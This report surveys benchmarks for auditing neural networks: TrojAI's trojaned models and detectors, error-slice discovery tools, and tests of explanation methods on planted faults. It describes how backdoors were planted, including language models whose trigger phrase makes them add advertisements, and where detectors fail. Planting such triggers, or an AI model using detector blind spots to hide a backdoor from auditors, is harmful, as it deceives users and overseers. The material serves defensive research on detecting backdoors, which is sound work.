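The labels for 22 cases that use polynomial networks are less certain than the rest. Troxell and colleagues searched numerically from 50 random starting points for an input where the network's answer changes, and kept a case if they found none. A failed search is good evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

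Both benchmarks use small artificial networks. The inputs in *SoundnessBench* contain at most 75 numbers, far fewer than a photograph of a road sign does. The benchmarks are therefore good for finding bugs in verifiers, but they cannot show how often a verifier would reach an answer on a network that a car maker might use.

### TrojAI's models and triggers

A trojan label applies to the whole network. The largest collection of trojaned networks discussed here comes from TrojAI, which the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, and outside research teams built the detectors. The programme worked in rounds, each with a new set of networks. Reese and colleagues list 19,264 networks, which the table groups by type. These include 334 that the programme built for rounds on removing trojans.

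| Type of network | Number | Example of a trigger and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6,790 | A coloured shape on a sign changes the sign's label |
| Object detection | 918 | A patch on one zebra makes the network miss that zebra |
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6,882 | A word or phrase changes the answer |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | A cross of lava squares makes an agent in a simple game enter the lava |
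| Cyber security | 2,568 | Certain file properties make malware look harmless |
| Large language models | 194 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement to its answer |

The simplest trojans use a global trigger, which makes the network give any picture the same wrong label. Others are class-conditional, so that the trigger might make the network label stop signs as speed-limit signs but still label all other signs correctly. To plant these, the builders also put the trigger on pictures of other classes and kept the correct labels, because otherwise the network could have learned to treat the trigger itself as a sign. Some triggers worked only in a certain place, such as the lower left of the sign, or only in a certain colour. A single network could have up to four triggers.

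In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In one of TrojAI's games, the agent had to get across a grid without stepping on squares of lava. The builders planted a trigger by rewarding the agent for stepping into a cross of five lava squares whenever one came into view. Lava was placed at random, so the cross could also appear by chance. An earlier version of the game used a trigger that altered all the numbers the agent received about its surroundings. That would be harder for an attacker to arrange, because it requires tampering with the signal between the sensor and the network.

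For the cyber-security rounds, the builders put the trigger into files that really were harmless, so the network learned to associate the trigger with harmless files. An attacker could then add the same trigger to malware to get it classified as harmless. Because the training labels were correct, checking them would not have revealed the trojan.

In the first language-model round, the builders paired fixed trigger phrases with fixed responses, which made detection too easy. A model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury", because those words appeared together so often in its training data. The builders then switched to trojans that change the content of the answer. One model answers the question correctly and then adds an advertisement for an invented product, often one related to the question. The wording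 of the advertisement varies, but the trigger is still a fixed word or phrase.

### Sealed tests and false alarms

Most rounds had three sets of networks. Teams developed their detectors on a labeled training set, and NIST ran the detectors on a test set kept on its own servers. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they could still overfit by gradually tuning a detector to the hidden test networks. To measure this overfitting, NIST kept a third, holdout set for occasional use. In the first image round, the test and holdout sets had 100 networks each.

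None of the three language-model rounds had a holdout set, so the most widely used kind of model lacked this check on overfitting. One of these rounds had only 12 networks in its test set.

Sealing the test set also kept people from examining the networks by hand. TrojAI was meant to produce automatic detectors, and a researcher who could see a network's outputs might have spotted the trojan without one.

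Networks had to meet accuracy requirements before they could enter a round, partly to prevent false alarms. Suppose a clean classifier often misreads "Speed Limit 20" as "Speed Limit 70". A detector searching for a small patch that causes this mistake will easily find one, because the network is already prone to it. It may then report a trojan when the network is just bad at telling the two signs apart.

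Resistance to adversarial patterns served the same purpose, because it made a planted trigger easier to distinguish from an ordinary adversarial patch. Teams still had to add filters to their detectors to remove false alarms, which were often ordinary misclassifications.

Choosing the networks this way made the test fairer but less realistic. A buyer's network may be less accurate or less resistant to adversarial patterns, and detectors would probably raise more false alarms on it. The accuracy requirements also contributed to a lot of extra work. In one sentiment round in 2021, the builders used 2,664 networks and had 15,464 left over, though some of these were simply surplus.

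### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams developed two main types of detector. One, weight analysis, looks for traces of a trojan in a network's weights. The developer takes networks known to be clean or trojaned and calculates summary statistics for each layer's weights, such as the largest value, the mean and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart from these statistics. To test a new network, the detector calculates the same statistics and passes them to the classifier.

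This method is fast because the detector never runs the suspect network. Reese and colleagues found that the method works best on small networks when it has labelled examples to learn from. It does much worse on large and complex networks, where a trojan's changes are statistically insignificant among so many weights.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer to a pattern that could cause it. For an image classifier, a typical search looks for the patch that minimises

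*average loss for the suspected wrong answer on patched pictures + c × size of the patch*

The first term is low when the patch reliably produces the suspected answer. The second term penalises large patches, and the number c sets how much size matters. The detector adjusts the patch step by step to lower the total, then repeats the search for every other possible answer. Neural Cleanse, an early tool of this kind, compares the resulting patches. If a tiny patch makes the network read any sign as "Speed Limit 70", while every other answer needs a patch covering half the picture, the network probably has a trojan.

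Several of TrojAI's triggers make this search harder. A class-conditional trigger has no effect on most pictures, so the detector may have to search separately for each pair of correct and wrong labels. With 41 types of sign, that means 1,640 searches instead of 41. A sepia tone over the whole picture violates the assumption that the trigger is small. Text is harder still because the detector cannot change a word gradually as it can a pixel. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

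Despite these difficulties, Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew larger. Its main disadvantage is how much computing it needs. For a buyer with one large network and no labelled examples, it is the more promising of the two approaches.

### What the detection results show

A detector's average score can hide a serious weakness. While designing a round on Android apps, the builders tried several existing trojan detectors. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on trojans planted by one method. An attacker who knew these results would choose that method. For a buyer worried about a deliberate attack, the lowest score for any planting method therefore matters more than the average.

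Success on one type of network also doesn't reliably predict success on another. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked well on images often failed on text, because the data and the networks are so different. The teams could often reuse the general idea, but they had to do significant work to adapt it.

Transferring a detector between text tasks may be easier than transferring one from images to text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents TABDet, a detector that converts the raw output scores of models for different tasks into a common form. The paper reports that TABDet does better than detectors built for one task. It also introduces AttenTD, a detector based on the observation that parts of a trojaned model focus on the trigger words regardless of the context. The paper also releases a set of trojaned versions of BERT, a text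 model from 2018.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete and requiring too much computation. But they also report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, a detector for these models, compared with 0.61 for the baseline methods. BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger.

Searching for the response helps when the response is nearly fixed, because once it has begun, the model gives each next word a high probability. TrojAI's language models suited this search fairly well because their triggers were fixed phrases and many of their responses were predictable. Reese and colleagues describe research in which a whole topic, such as computer science, acts as the trigger, so there is no particular phrase to find. High scores on fixed phrases are weak evidence that a tool can detect trojans of that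 kind.

The small number of models is another reason for caution. If six of the 12 models in a test set are clean, a detector that raises no false alarms on those six could still, at 95% confidence, wrongly flag nearly 40% of clean models in general.

TrojAI's builders made all their trojaned language models by fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. BackdoorLLM, a 2024 benchmark, also includes trojans planted by editing the weights, steering the model's internal activations or tampering with its written reasoning steps. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for trojans by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which requires a copy of the original model.

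### Natural trojans and the meaning of "clean"

Ordinary training can leave natural vulnerabilities, also called natural trojans, in a clean network. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass because most cows in its training pictures stand in fields. An attacker might be able to exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. For example, a leafy pattern behind a speed-limit sign might make the sign classifier label the sign "stop".

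Natural trojans make the label "clean" ambiguous. In TrojAI, it means that the builders did not plant a trojan. A trigger inversion tool examines how the network behaves now, so if it correctly finds a natural trojan in a network labeled clean, the finding counts as a false alarm.

This limits the score that even an excellent detector can reach. Suppose 10% of the clean networks have natural trojans, and a detector finds every exploitable trigger but cannot distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. It always ranks a trojaned network above a clean one without a natural trojan, but only half the time above a clean one with a natural trojan. Its AUC is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. The 10% is illustrative, but it is in line with the share of clean models that TrojAI's best detectors all wrongly flagged.

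A benchmark could deal with this by giving each network two labels, one for whether the builders planted a trojan and one for whether a standard search can find a patch that reliably changes the network's answers. A buyer needs both because a planted trojan is a reason to stop trusting the supplier, while a natural one may only mean that the network needs better training images. The second label would still be uncertain when the search finds nothing, since *SoundnessBench* shows that thousands of attempts can fail to find a counterexample that exists.

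## How do benchmarks test whether a tool finds the kinds of input a model gets wrong?

A network can fail on a whole kind of picture without any trigger or attacker. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. A classifier trained on such X-rays can get most of them right by recognising the drain. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described classifiers like this, which often made mistakes on patients without a drain. Some of those patients may have a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet, so a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Eyuboglu and colleagues use these classifiers to introduce the problem of hidden error slices.

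An engineer who knew which X-rays showed a drain could compare the classifier's accuracy on X-rays with and without one. Usually nobody has recorded this, so a slice discovery method has to work from the pictures, their correct labels and the classifier's answers. Many methods turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures, and look for clusters where the classifier makes many mistakes. Somebody still has to work out what the pictures in each cluster have in common.

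### Building slices of known strength

The *Domino* framework creates test cases from datasets that have more labels than the task needs. One of them, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as blond hair. The builders choose a target for the model to predict and a second attribute to define the slice. Because that attribute is an existing label, a person can name what the slice represents. They then alter the training data in one of three ways, with a number α setting the strength of the change.

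| Kind of slice | What α measures | Range of α | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Share of a class that belongs to one subclass | 0.01 to 0.1 | Few training photographs were taken at night |
| Correlation | Correlation between the target and another attribute | 0.2 to 0.8 | Most collapsed lungs appear with a drain |
| Noisy label | Share of wrong labels within a subclass | 0.01 to 0.3 | Annotators mislabel street signs from another country |

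For a correlation slice, the builders choose how many pictures of each combination to keep. Suppose they want 1,000 X-rays, half with a collapsed lung and half with a drain. The number that should show both is

*X-rays with both = 250 × (1 + α)*

With α = 0.6, 400 images show both a collapsed lung and a drain, 100 show a collapsed lung without a drain, 100 show a drain and a healthy lung, and 400 show neither. A classifier that relies on drains will fail on the two slices of 100.

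The builders then train a new network on each altered dataset. They keep the test case only if the network's accuracy is more than 10 percentage points lower on the slice than on all other examples. Of the 1,235 test cases they kept, 984 use everyday photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. Correlation slices make up 706 of the cases, noisy-label slices 327 and rare slices 202. A tool's average score over the whole collection therefore mostly reflects how well it finds correlation slices in photographs.

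Eyuboglu and colleagues built another 1,603 test cases with simulated predictions, so a tool has no other coherent slice to find. For X-rays, the simulated classifier is right 40% of the time on the slice and 80% elsewhere. That 40-point gap is four times the minimum for a trained network. Tools often scored higher on the simulated cases than on those with trained networks.

Simulating predictions also changed which design looked better. With simulated predictions on photographs, embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, beat embeddings from a model trained on pictures alone by 9 percentage points. With trained networks, the two did equally well. A developer who tested only on simulated predictions would have concluded that training on text helps to find slices in photographs.

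### What tools could find in 2022

Eyuboglu and colleagues also introduced a slice discovery tool, likewise named Domino. It first computes an embedding of each picture, using CLIP for photographs. It then fits a statistical model that sorts the pictures into 25 groups by the similarity of their embeddings, correct labels and predictions. It returns the groups whose predictions differ most from the correct labels. Finally, it compares each group's average embedding with those of thousands of phrases and describes the group with the closest phrase.

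The framework counts a slice as found if at least one of the returned groups matches it closely enough:

*share of the group's pictures that belong to the slice > β*

where β is a chosen threshold. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier tools found no more than 23%. For photographs, the first phrase it suggested was the name of the slice or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. One of its first ten phrases was right in 49% to 57% of cases.

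Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, and all kinds were harder to find when α was low. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested a simple baseline that sorts pictures by their correct label and the model's answer. It beat Domino's own method of grouping on correlation slices in photographs.

In the X-ray example, suppose the classifier recognises 95% of the 400 collapsed lungs with a drain but only 40% of the 100 without one. It misses 20 with a drain and 60 without, so 75% of the missed collapsed lungs have no drain. Ten pictures drawn at random from these mistakes would therefore have a precision of 0.75 on average. A high score on a correlation slice is impressive only if it beats this baseline, although a user shown the random pictures would still have to notice that the drains are missing.

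### Labelled failures on which the model did well

Eyuboglu and colleagues released a public collection of 886 test cases called dcbench. Of these, 520 have correlation slices, 248 have noisy-label slices and 118 have rare slices. Many cases list more than one slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) checked the models' accuracy and found that on several of the slices labelled as failures, the model did better than its overall average, but the paper does not say how many.

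A slice with above-average accuracy cannot meet the framework's 10-point requirement, because the model does worse on the remaining pictures. Such a slice could get into the collection if, for example, the model leans towards one answer. In the X-ray example, the builders expect failures both on collapsed lungs without a drain and on healthy lungs with one. If the classifier labels uncertain cases "healthy", it will miss many of the collapsed lungs but get most of the healthy ones right, so only the first slice is a real failure.

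Mislabelled slices make earlier scores too low for tools that correctly focus on errors. Suppose a test case lists two slices as failures, but the model fails on only one. A perfect tool would return only the real failure, so its average precision might be 0.5 instead of 1. A tool that grouped similar pictures without regard to errors might find both slices and score higher. The mislabelling could therefore change the tools' ranking as well as their scores.

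It is unclear how much this affects the 36% result, which comes from the full collection of 1,235 cases. Both collections contain 520 correlation cases made from photographs, so they probably share at least those. Nobody can correct the 36% figure without a count of the mislabelled slices, so it is best treated as a rough starting point.

Yu and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping only the slice with the lowest accuracy in each test case. This removes many of the wrong labels, but the worst slice could still fall short of the 10-point gap. It would be safer to check the gap for every listed slice and publish its size.

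They then compared four tools on the corrected cases, including their own, MCSD. It links each picture to the ten others with the most similar embeddings and selects a small group of pictures that maximises

*total loss on the selected pictures + λ × number of links among them*

The first term favours pictures the model gets wrong. The second favours pictures that resemble each other, and λ sets how much resemblance matters. The table gives the average precision at 10 as a percentage.

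| Tool | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD's average precision is 9 to 11 points higher than Domino's on every kind of slice. The earlier 36% is the share of slices found, so it can't be compared with these figures. Even with the best tool, about half of the top ten pictures for a correlation slice did not belong to that slice.

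Yu and colleagues also propose using the average number of links per picture to measure how coherent a group is when no slice labels exist. MCSD comes first on this measure too, but that is weak evidence because the tool was designed to maximise it.

A better test of usefulness is whether a discovered slice helps to repair the model. On a chest X-ray dataset, MCSD found that a classifier did badly on ill patients photographed from the front and healthy patients photographed from the left. Yu and colleagues added X-rays of these kinds to the training data and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40.3% to 70.1%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen X-rays raised it to only 50.0%, so most of the gain came from choosing X-rays that matched the slices.

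### Slices from real detection errors

Domino's test cases give each picture a single label, but a car's camera system has to find many objects in one picture. If it finds ten cars but misses a bicycle behind a pedestrian, marking the whole picture as a failure doesn't show which object it missed. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, introduced a benchmark called GESD that labels individual objects.

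These faults are errors the models made on their own, rather than planted ones. Four object detectors and one segmentation model, which marks the exact outline of each object, were run on more than 12,000 public images. Three computer vision researchers examined the errors and described 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and rubbish containers that look like trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each slice.

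To avoid the unlisted-fault problem, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' answers with correct ones for every object outside the 42 slices.

Editing the networks' answers makes scoring fairer but the task easier, because every mistake a tool finds then belongs to one of the labelled slices. A real detector also makes scattered mistakes, which a tool has to separate from the systematic ones. Because the edited answers no longer match what the networks produce, the benchmark is a poor fit for white-box tools that look for the cause of a mistake in the weights.

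Their own tool, GH-ESD, starts with descriptions of possible failures. A language model generates some from its general knowledge of the task and others from captions of the images. A second model, which processes images and text, scores how well each object fits each description. GH-ESD keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. For example, it rejected "very distant cars" because errors showed no consistent trend as the fit improved.

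On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, the best competing tool. HiBug2 gives objects tags such as "occluded" and searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. It produced 3,666 slices, while GH-ESD produced 102. Tags can record that a bicycle is partly hidden, but they are less suited to recording that a person is in front of it. With only 21 detection slices, GH-ESD's lead of 0.10 is encouraging but not conclusive. When HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD, the two had almost the same precision on the top five objects, at 0.77 and 0.78.

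GH-ESD also did well when Zhang and colleagues compared the wording of its descriptions with the experts' slices. A language model rated 74% of GH-ESD's descriptions as relevant to a real slice and rated 90% of the slices as covered by the descriptions together. For HiBug2, the figures were 36% and 71%. This comparison is less reliable than precision at 10 because the same language model wrote GH-ESD's descriptions and may have given higher ratings to its own wording.

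GH-ESD scored 0.62, almost as much as HiBug2, when it used only the descriptions suggested from general knowledge, and 0.21 when it used only those based on the images. Most of the slices in GESD therefore seem to be difficulties that a well-informed person would expect, such as objects hiding one another. A tool could do well on the benchmark and still miss an unexpected failure, such as a classifier's reliance on chest drains.

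### Purity beyond the top ten

Precision at 10 shows whether the best examples in a group are right, but a user may look at the whole group. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, therefore also report a score called matched ground-truth group frequency, or MGF. For each true slice, they take the discovered group that matches it best and calculate

*MGF = members of the true slice in the group ÷ all pictures in the group*

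They then average the result over the true slices. Suppose a tool returns 200 X-rays and ranks them by how well they fit the group. If the top ten all lack a drain but only 40 of the 200 do, precision at 10 is 1 and MGF is 0.2. A user who looked at the whole group might never notice the missing drains. The paper acknowledges that MGF can favour small groups. A group of just one correct picture would get a perfect score, so it helps to report the size of each group too.

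CB-SLICE is a tool for concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, then choose a label using only those predictions. CB-SLICE changes one predicted feature at a time to see which ones affect the wrong answers most. It then groups mistakes that share a pattern in those features, and explains each group by listing the features that define it.

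Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with two known slices each. In Waterbirds, the network learns to associate water birds with water and land birds with land, and tends to fail when a bird appears against the other background. In MetaShift, it learns to associate cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones, and tends to fail in the same way. In MNIST-Sum, an artificial dataset, the network adds two handwritten digits. The dataset's builders coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, so that the network would struggle with pairs of 1s that weren't red, and made pairs of 2s rare. The table compares Domino and CB-SLICE on networks whose two stages were trained together, with precision at 10 first and MGF second.

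| Dataset | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

On MetaShift, the two tools scored about equally well on precision at 10, but fewer than half of the images in Domino's matched groups belonged to the right slice.

CB-SLICE had an important advantage, however, because the features its networks learned to predict included the ones that defined the slices, such as the background behind the bird or the red colour of the digits. In the X-ray case, this would require labelling every picture for the drain, and an engineer could use those labels to calculate the drop in accuracy directly. The results therefore show that CB-SLICE can pick the relevant feature out of a list that contains it, but they are weaker evidence that it could find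 a fault involving a feature nobody had thought to label.

The tool also found failures that were not on the benchmark's list. One group in MNIST-Sum consisted of pictures in which the network read a 3 on the right as a 2. Such a group can be useful to a developer, but finding it does not raise either score.

Scores for the same tool also vary a lot between papers. Domino's precision at 10 on Waterbirds was between 0.53 and 0.72 in the tests by Konforti and colleagues, depending on the network, but 1.00 in those by Zhang and colleagues, which were set up differently. In the official validation pictures, the background is not tied to the type of bird. Konforti and colleagues replaced them with a sample from the training pictures, where birds on the wrong background are much less common, which probably made the slices harder to find. They also gave Domino fewer chances of a good match by using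 between 2 and 20 groups, chosen with a general measure of cluster quality, whereas its developers had started with 25.

In the set-up used by Zhang and colleagues, three other tools also scored 1.00 on Waterbirds, so results on that dataset no longer separated them. NICO++, which has more varied backgrounds, was still difficult. Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27 and GH-ESD between 0.64 and 0.69, depending on how strongly the background was correlated with the object. Tools have clearly improved since 2022, but later papers use different test cases and measures, so their results can't be compared directly with Domino's original 36%.

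### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Finding the right pictures is useful only if people can work out what they have in common. In 2023, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested this with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. The researchers trained an object recogniser without planting any faults. They collected 60 groups of pictures: 20 from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot and 20 made up of pictures chosen at random from the recogniser's mistakes. Each group showed one type of object, such as trains or broccoli.

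Each student saw 12 groups of pictures, without being told where the groups came from, and wrote a description of where the model seemed to fail. The researchers then looked for new pictures that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy on that type of object.

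Descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for the random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant.

These percentages leave out 44 of the students' 180 descriptions, because the researchers could not find the 15 matching pictures needed to test each of them. The results therefore provide little evidence about failures on rare kinds of picture. Three students saw each group, so the descriptions were not independent, and the real uncertainty is probably greater than the standard errors of 7 to 8 percentage points.

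Students also reported how many of the 20 pictures they saw matched their description, and this number had almost no relationship to whether the description was correct. When they said at least 15 matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools.

Slice discovery tools look for mistakes, so they can suggest that a model fails on a kind of input even when its error rate there is no higher than usual. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 20 of 400 stop signs in snow, which is no worse than its usual error rate. A tool might put those 20 pictures in one group. Anybody who saw the group would conclude that the classifier fails in snow, because every picture shows a snowy sign that it misread. The group leaves out the 380 snowy signs that the classifier read correctly. A car maker that believed the conclusion might spend money collecting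 snowy photographs it did not need.

The students also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the tools' groups, including one where they all said the model struggled with broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. A benchmark that relies on one person's description of each group therefore partly measures how that person interprets the groups.

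Testing a description on new pictures or texts guards against these mistakes, but finding matching examples takes work. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined 20 popular projects on a website for evaluating models and found that developers had defined almost all their slices by simple properties such as text length. Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to find the texts in a dataset that are about a topic the user names.

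In one example, a developer suspects that a filter for abusive comments wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss a comment that only mentions Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but SemSlicer can include it. However, if SemSlicer's language model also includes comments about Turkish politics that have nothing to do with religion, the measured error rate will no longer be the rate for comments about Muslims.

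## Do explanation tools help people find a planted fault?

Slice discovery tools sort pictures that an engineer already has, so they miss failures that don't appear in those pictures. Explanation tools are meant to show what a network responds to, and researchers have tested two main kinds on planted faults. Attribution methods, the saliency tools mentioned earlier, take one input and mark the parts that mattered for the network's answer, usually as a heat map. Feature synthesis methods generate pictures, or patches to paste into pictures, that make the network give a chosen answer.

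Suppose the sign classifier has the yellow-square trojan. A good attribution method would highlight the square when given a photograph of a stop sign with the square on it. A good feature synthesis tool would need only the answer "speed limit" to produce something that looks like a yellow square, so trigger inversion is a form of feature synthesis. A person still has to recognise the fault from either tool's output, so a benchmark has to test people as well as tools.

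### Four bugs and fifteen attribution methods

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of bug. To create the first bug, they put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network correctly sorted 97% of pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, showing that it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but this test was easier because the researchers built the map partly from each method's own output.

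The methods did worse on the other bugs. For the second, the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. The heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network trained on the same picture with the right label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. For the third, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, kept producing nearly the same maps, so they could not reveal the damage. For the fourth, they gave networks kinds of picture they had not been trained on, such as clothing. Some of the maps looked like those from a network trained on clothing, even though the pixel rankings from the two networks were almost unrelated.

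They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw pictures, the network's answers and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. A normal network got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods, and one trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1. The testers rejected the mislabelled network mainly because they could see its answers were wrong. They judged the networks with random weights or unfamiliar breeds in the same way.

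For the background bug, by contrast, most testers gave the heat map as their reason, because it did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Their median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some still recommended the network. The maps therefore helped a little with the one bug that the network's answers did not reveal. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely on the answers less when they know nothing about the task. For example, few people can tell when an X-ray is mislabelled.

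### Faults the user does not suspect

An engineer who already suspects the background knows what to look for in a heat map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without that suspicion. They planted three signals that had nothing to do with the task: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one data set, for example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. They checked that each fault was active with a score:

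*spurious score = pictures that switch to the tagged class when the tag is added ÷ all pictures tested*

The test used only untagged pictures that the network had put in some other class. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The table shows how closely each method's heat map resembled one that highlights only the tag, first for the faulty network and then for the normal one.

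| Attribution method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag in both networks. On the dog pictures, the gradient method highlighted it slightly more in the normal network, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the network depended on it. A benchmark without normal networks would have counted the highlighted tags as successes. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

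An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one, where no map can highlight it. On such pictures, the maps from the faulty and normal networks did differ, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. But an engineer with only one network has no normal network to compare it with.

The researchers then showed a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, and some saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. A control group saw only the network's predictions.

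People who had not been warned about spurious signals gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 out of 5 with any of the three explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Seeing the influential training pictures also lowered the normal network's median rating from 4 to 3, so some of this doubt was unrelated to the fault. Among people who had been warned, only TCAV lowered the faulty network's median rating to 2. TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of, so it is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to finding an unexpected fault.

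### Twelve trojans in one network

For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues planted all 12 of their trojans in one network. They started with a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They then trained it on the collection twice more with some pictures altered or relabelled. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

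| Type of trojan | Triggers | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature already in the picture | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

To plant a patch trojan, the researchers pasted the patch into one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed the label. They blurred the patch's edges so that the network would not just learn to respond to sharp edges. For the natural features, they changed only the labels, so that a photograph that already contained a fork, for example, was labeled "cicada". Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any picture, and the other half worked only on pictures of one class. The green star, for example, made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan.

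The 16 attribution methods were tested only on the patch trojans, using 100 pictures that contained a trigger. The score was the correlation between the heat map and a map of the trigger's true position, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated map. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods beat it modestly on average. Occlusion slides a square over the picture and records how much the network's answer changes when each part is covered. It has known weaknesses with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features, so its success with medium-sized patches may not extend to other faults.

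Some attribution methods do better in a different kind of test that uses trojans. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, saved copies of a network at intervals while it was learning a trojan, then checked whether a method's heat maps covered more of the trigger as the trojan grew stronger. In one example, the correlation between the two trends was 0.98 for a simple gradient method and 0.61 for LIME, which fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour around one input. An edge detector would fail this test because its output is the same for every copy of the network. But a method could pass and still highlight so much else that a user would overlook the trigger.

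He and colleagues designed the test because a common alternative can be misleading. That alternative deletes the parts of an input that a method marks as important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. In an example with computer code, deleting the 20% of words that either of two methods ranked highest lowered the confidence by about 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Any large deletion can confuse a network, so a big drop does not show that the method found the right words.

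### Asking a thousand people to name the trigger

Casper and colleagues tested nine feature synthesis tools with the eight-option survey described earlier. They surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all the tools combined. Each tool made 100 pictures for each trojan, and people saw the ten that worked best on the network.

The most successful tools searched for recognisable objects instead of adjusting pixels freely. Two of them, both robust feature-level adversaries, used an image generator to produce patches that caused the wrong answer. A third, SNAFUE, searched about 265,000 patches of real photographs for ones that the network processed similarly to such generated patches. TABOR, the trigger inversion tool, showed no convincing success. Its pictures were essentially noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that it sometimes scored above chance only because the noise looked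 more like the right option than the wrong ones. Asking people to describe the trigger in their own words would have avoided this problem.

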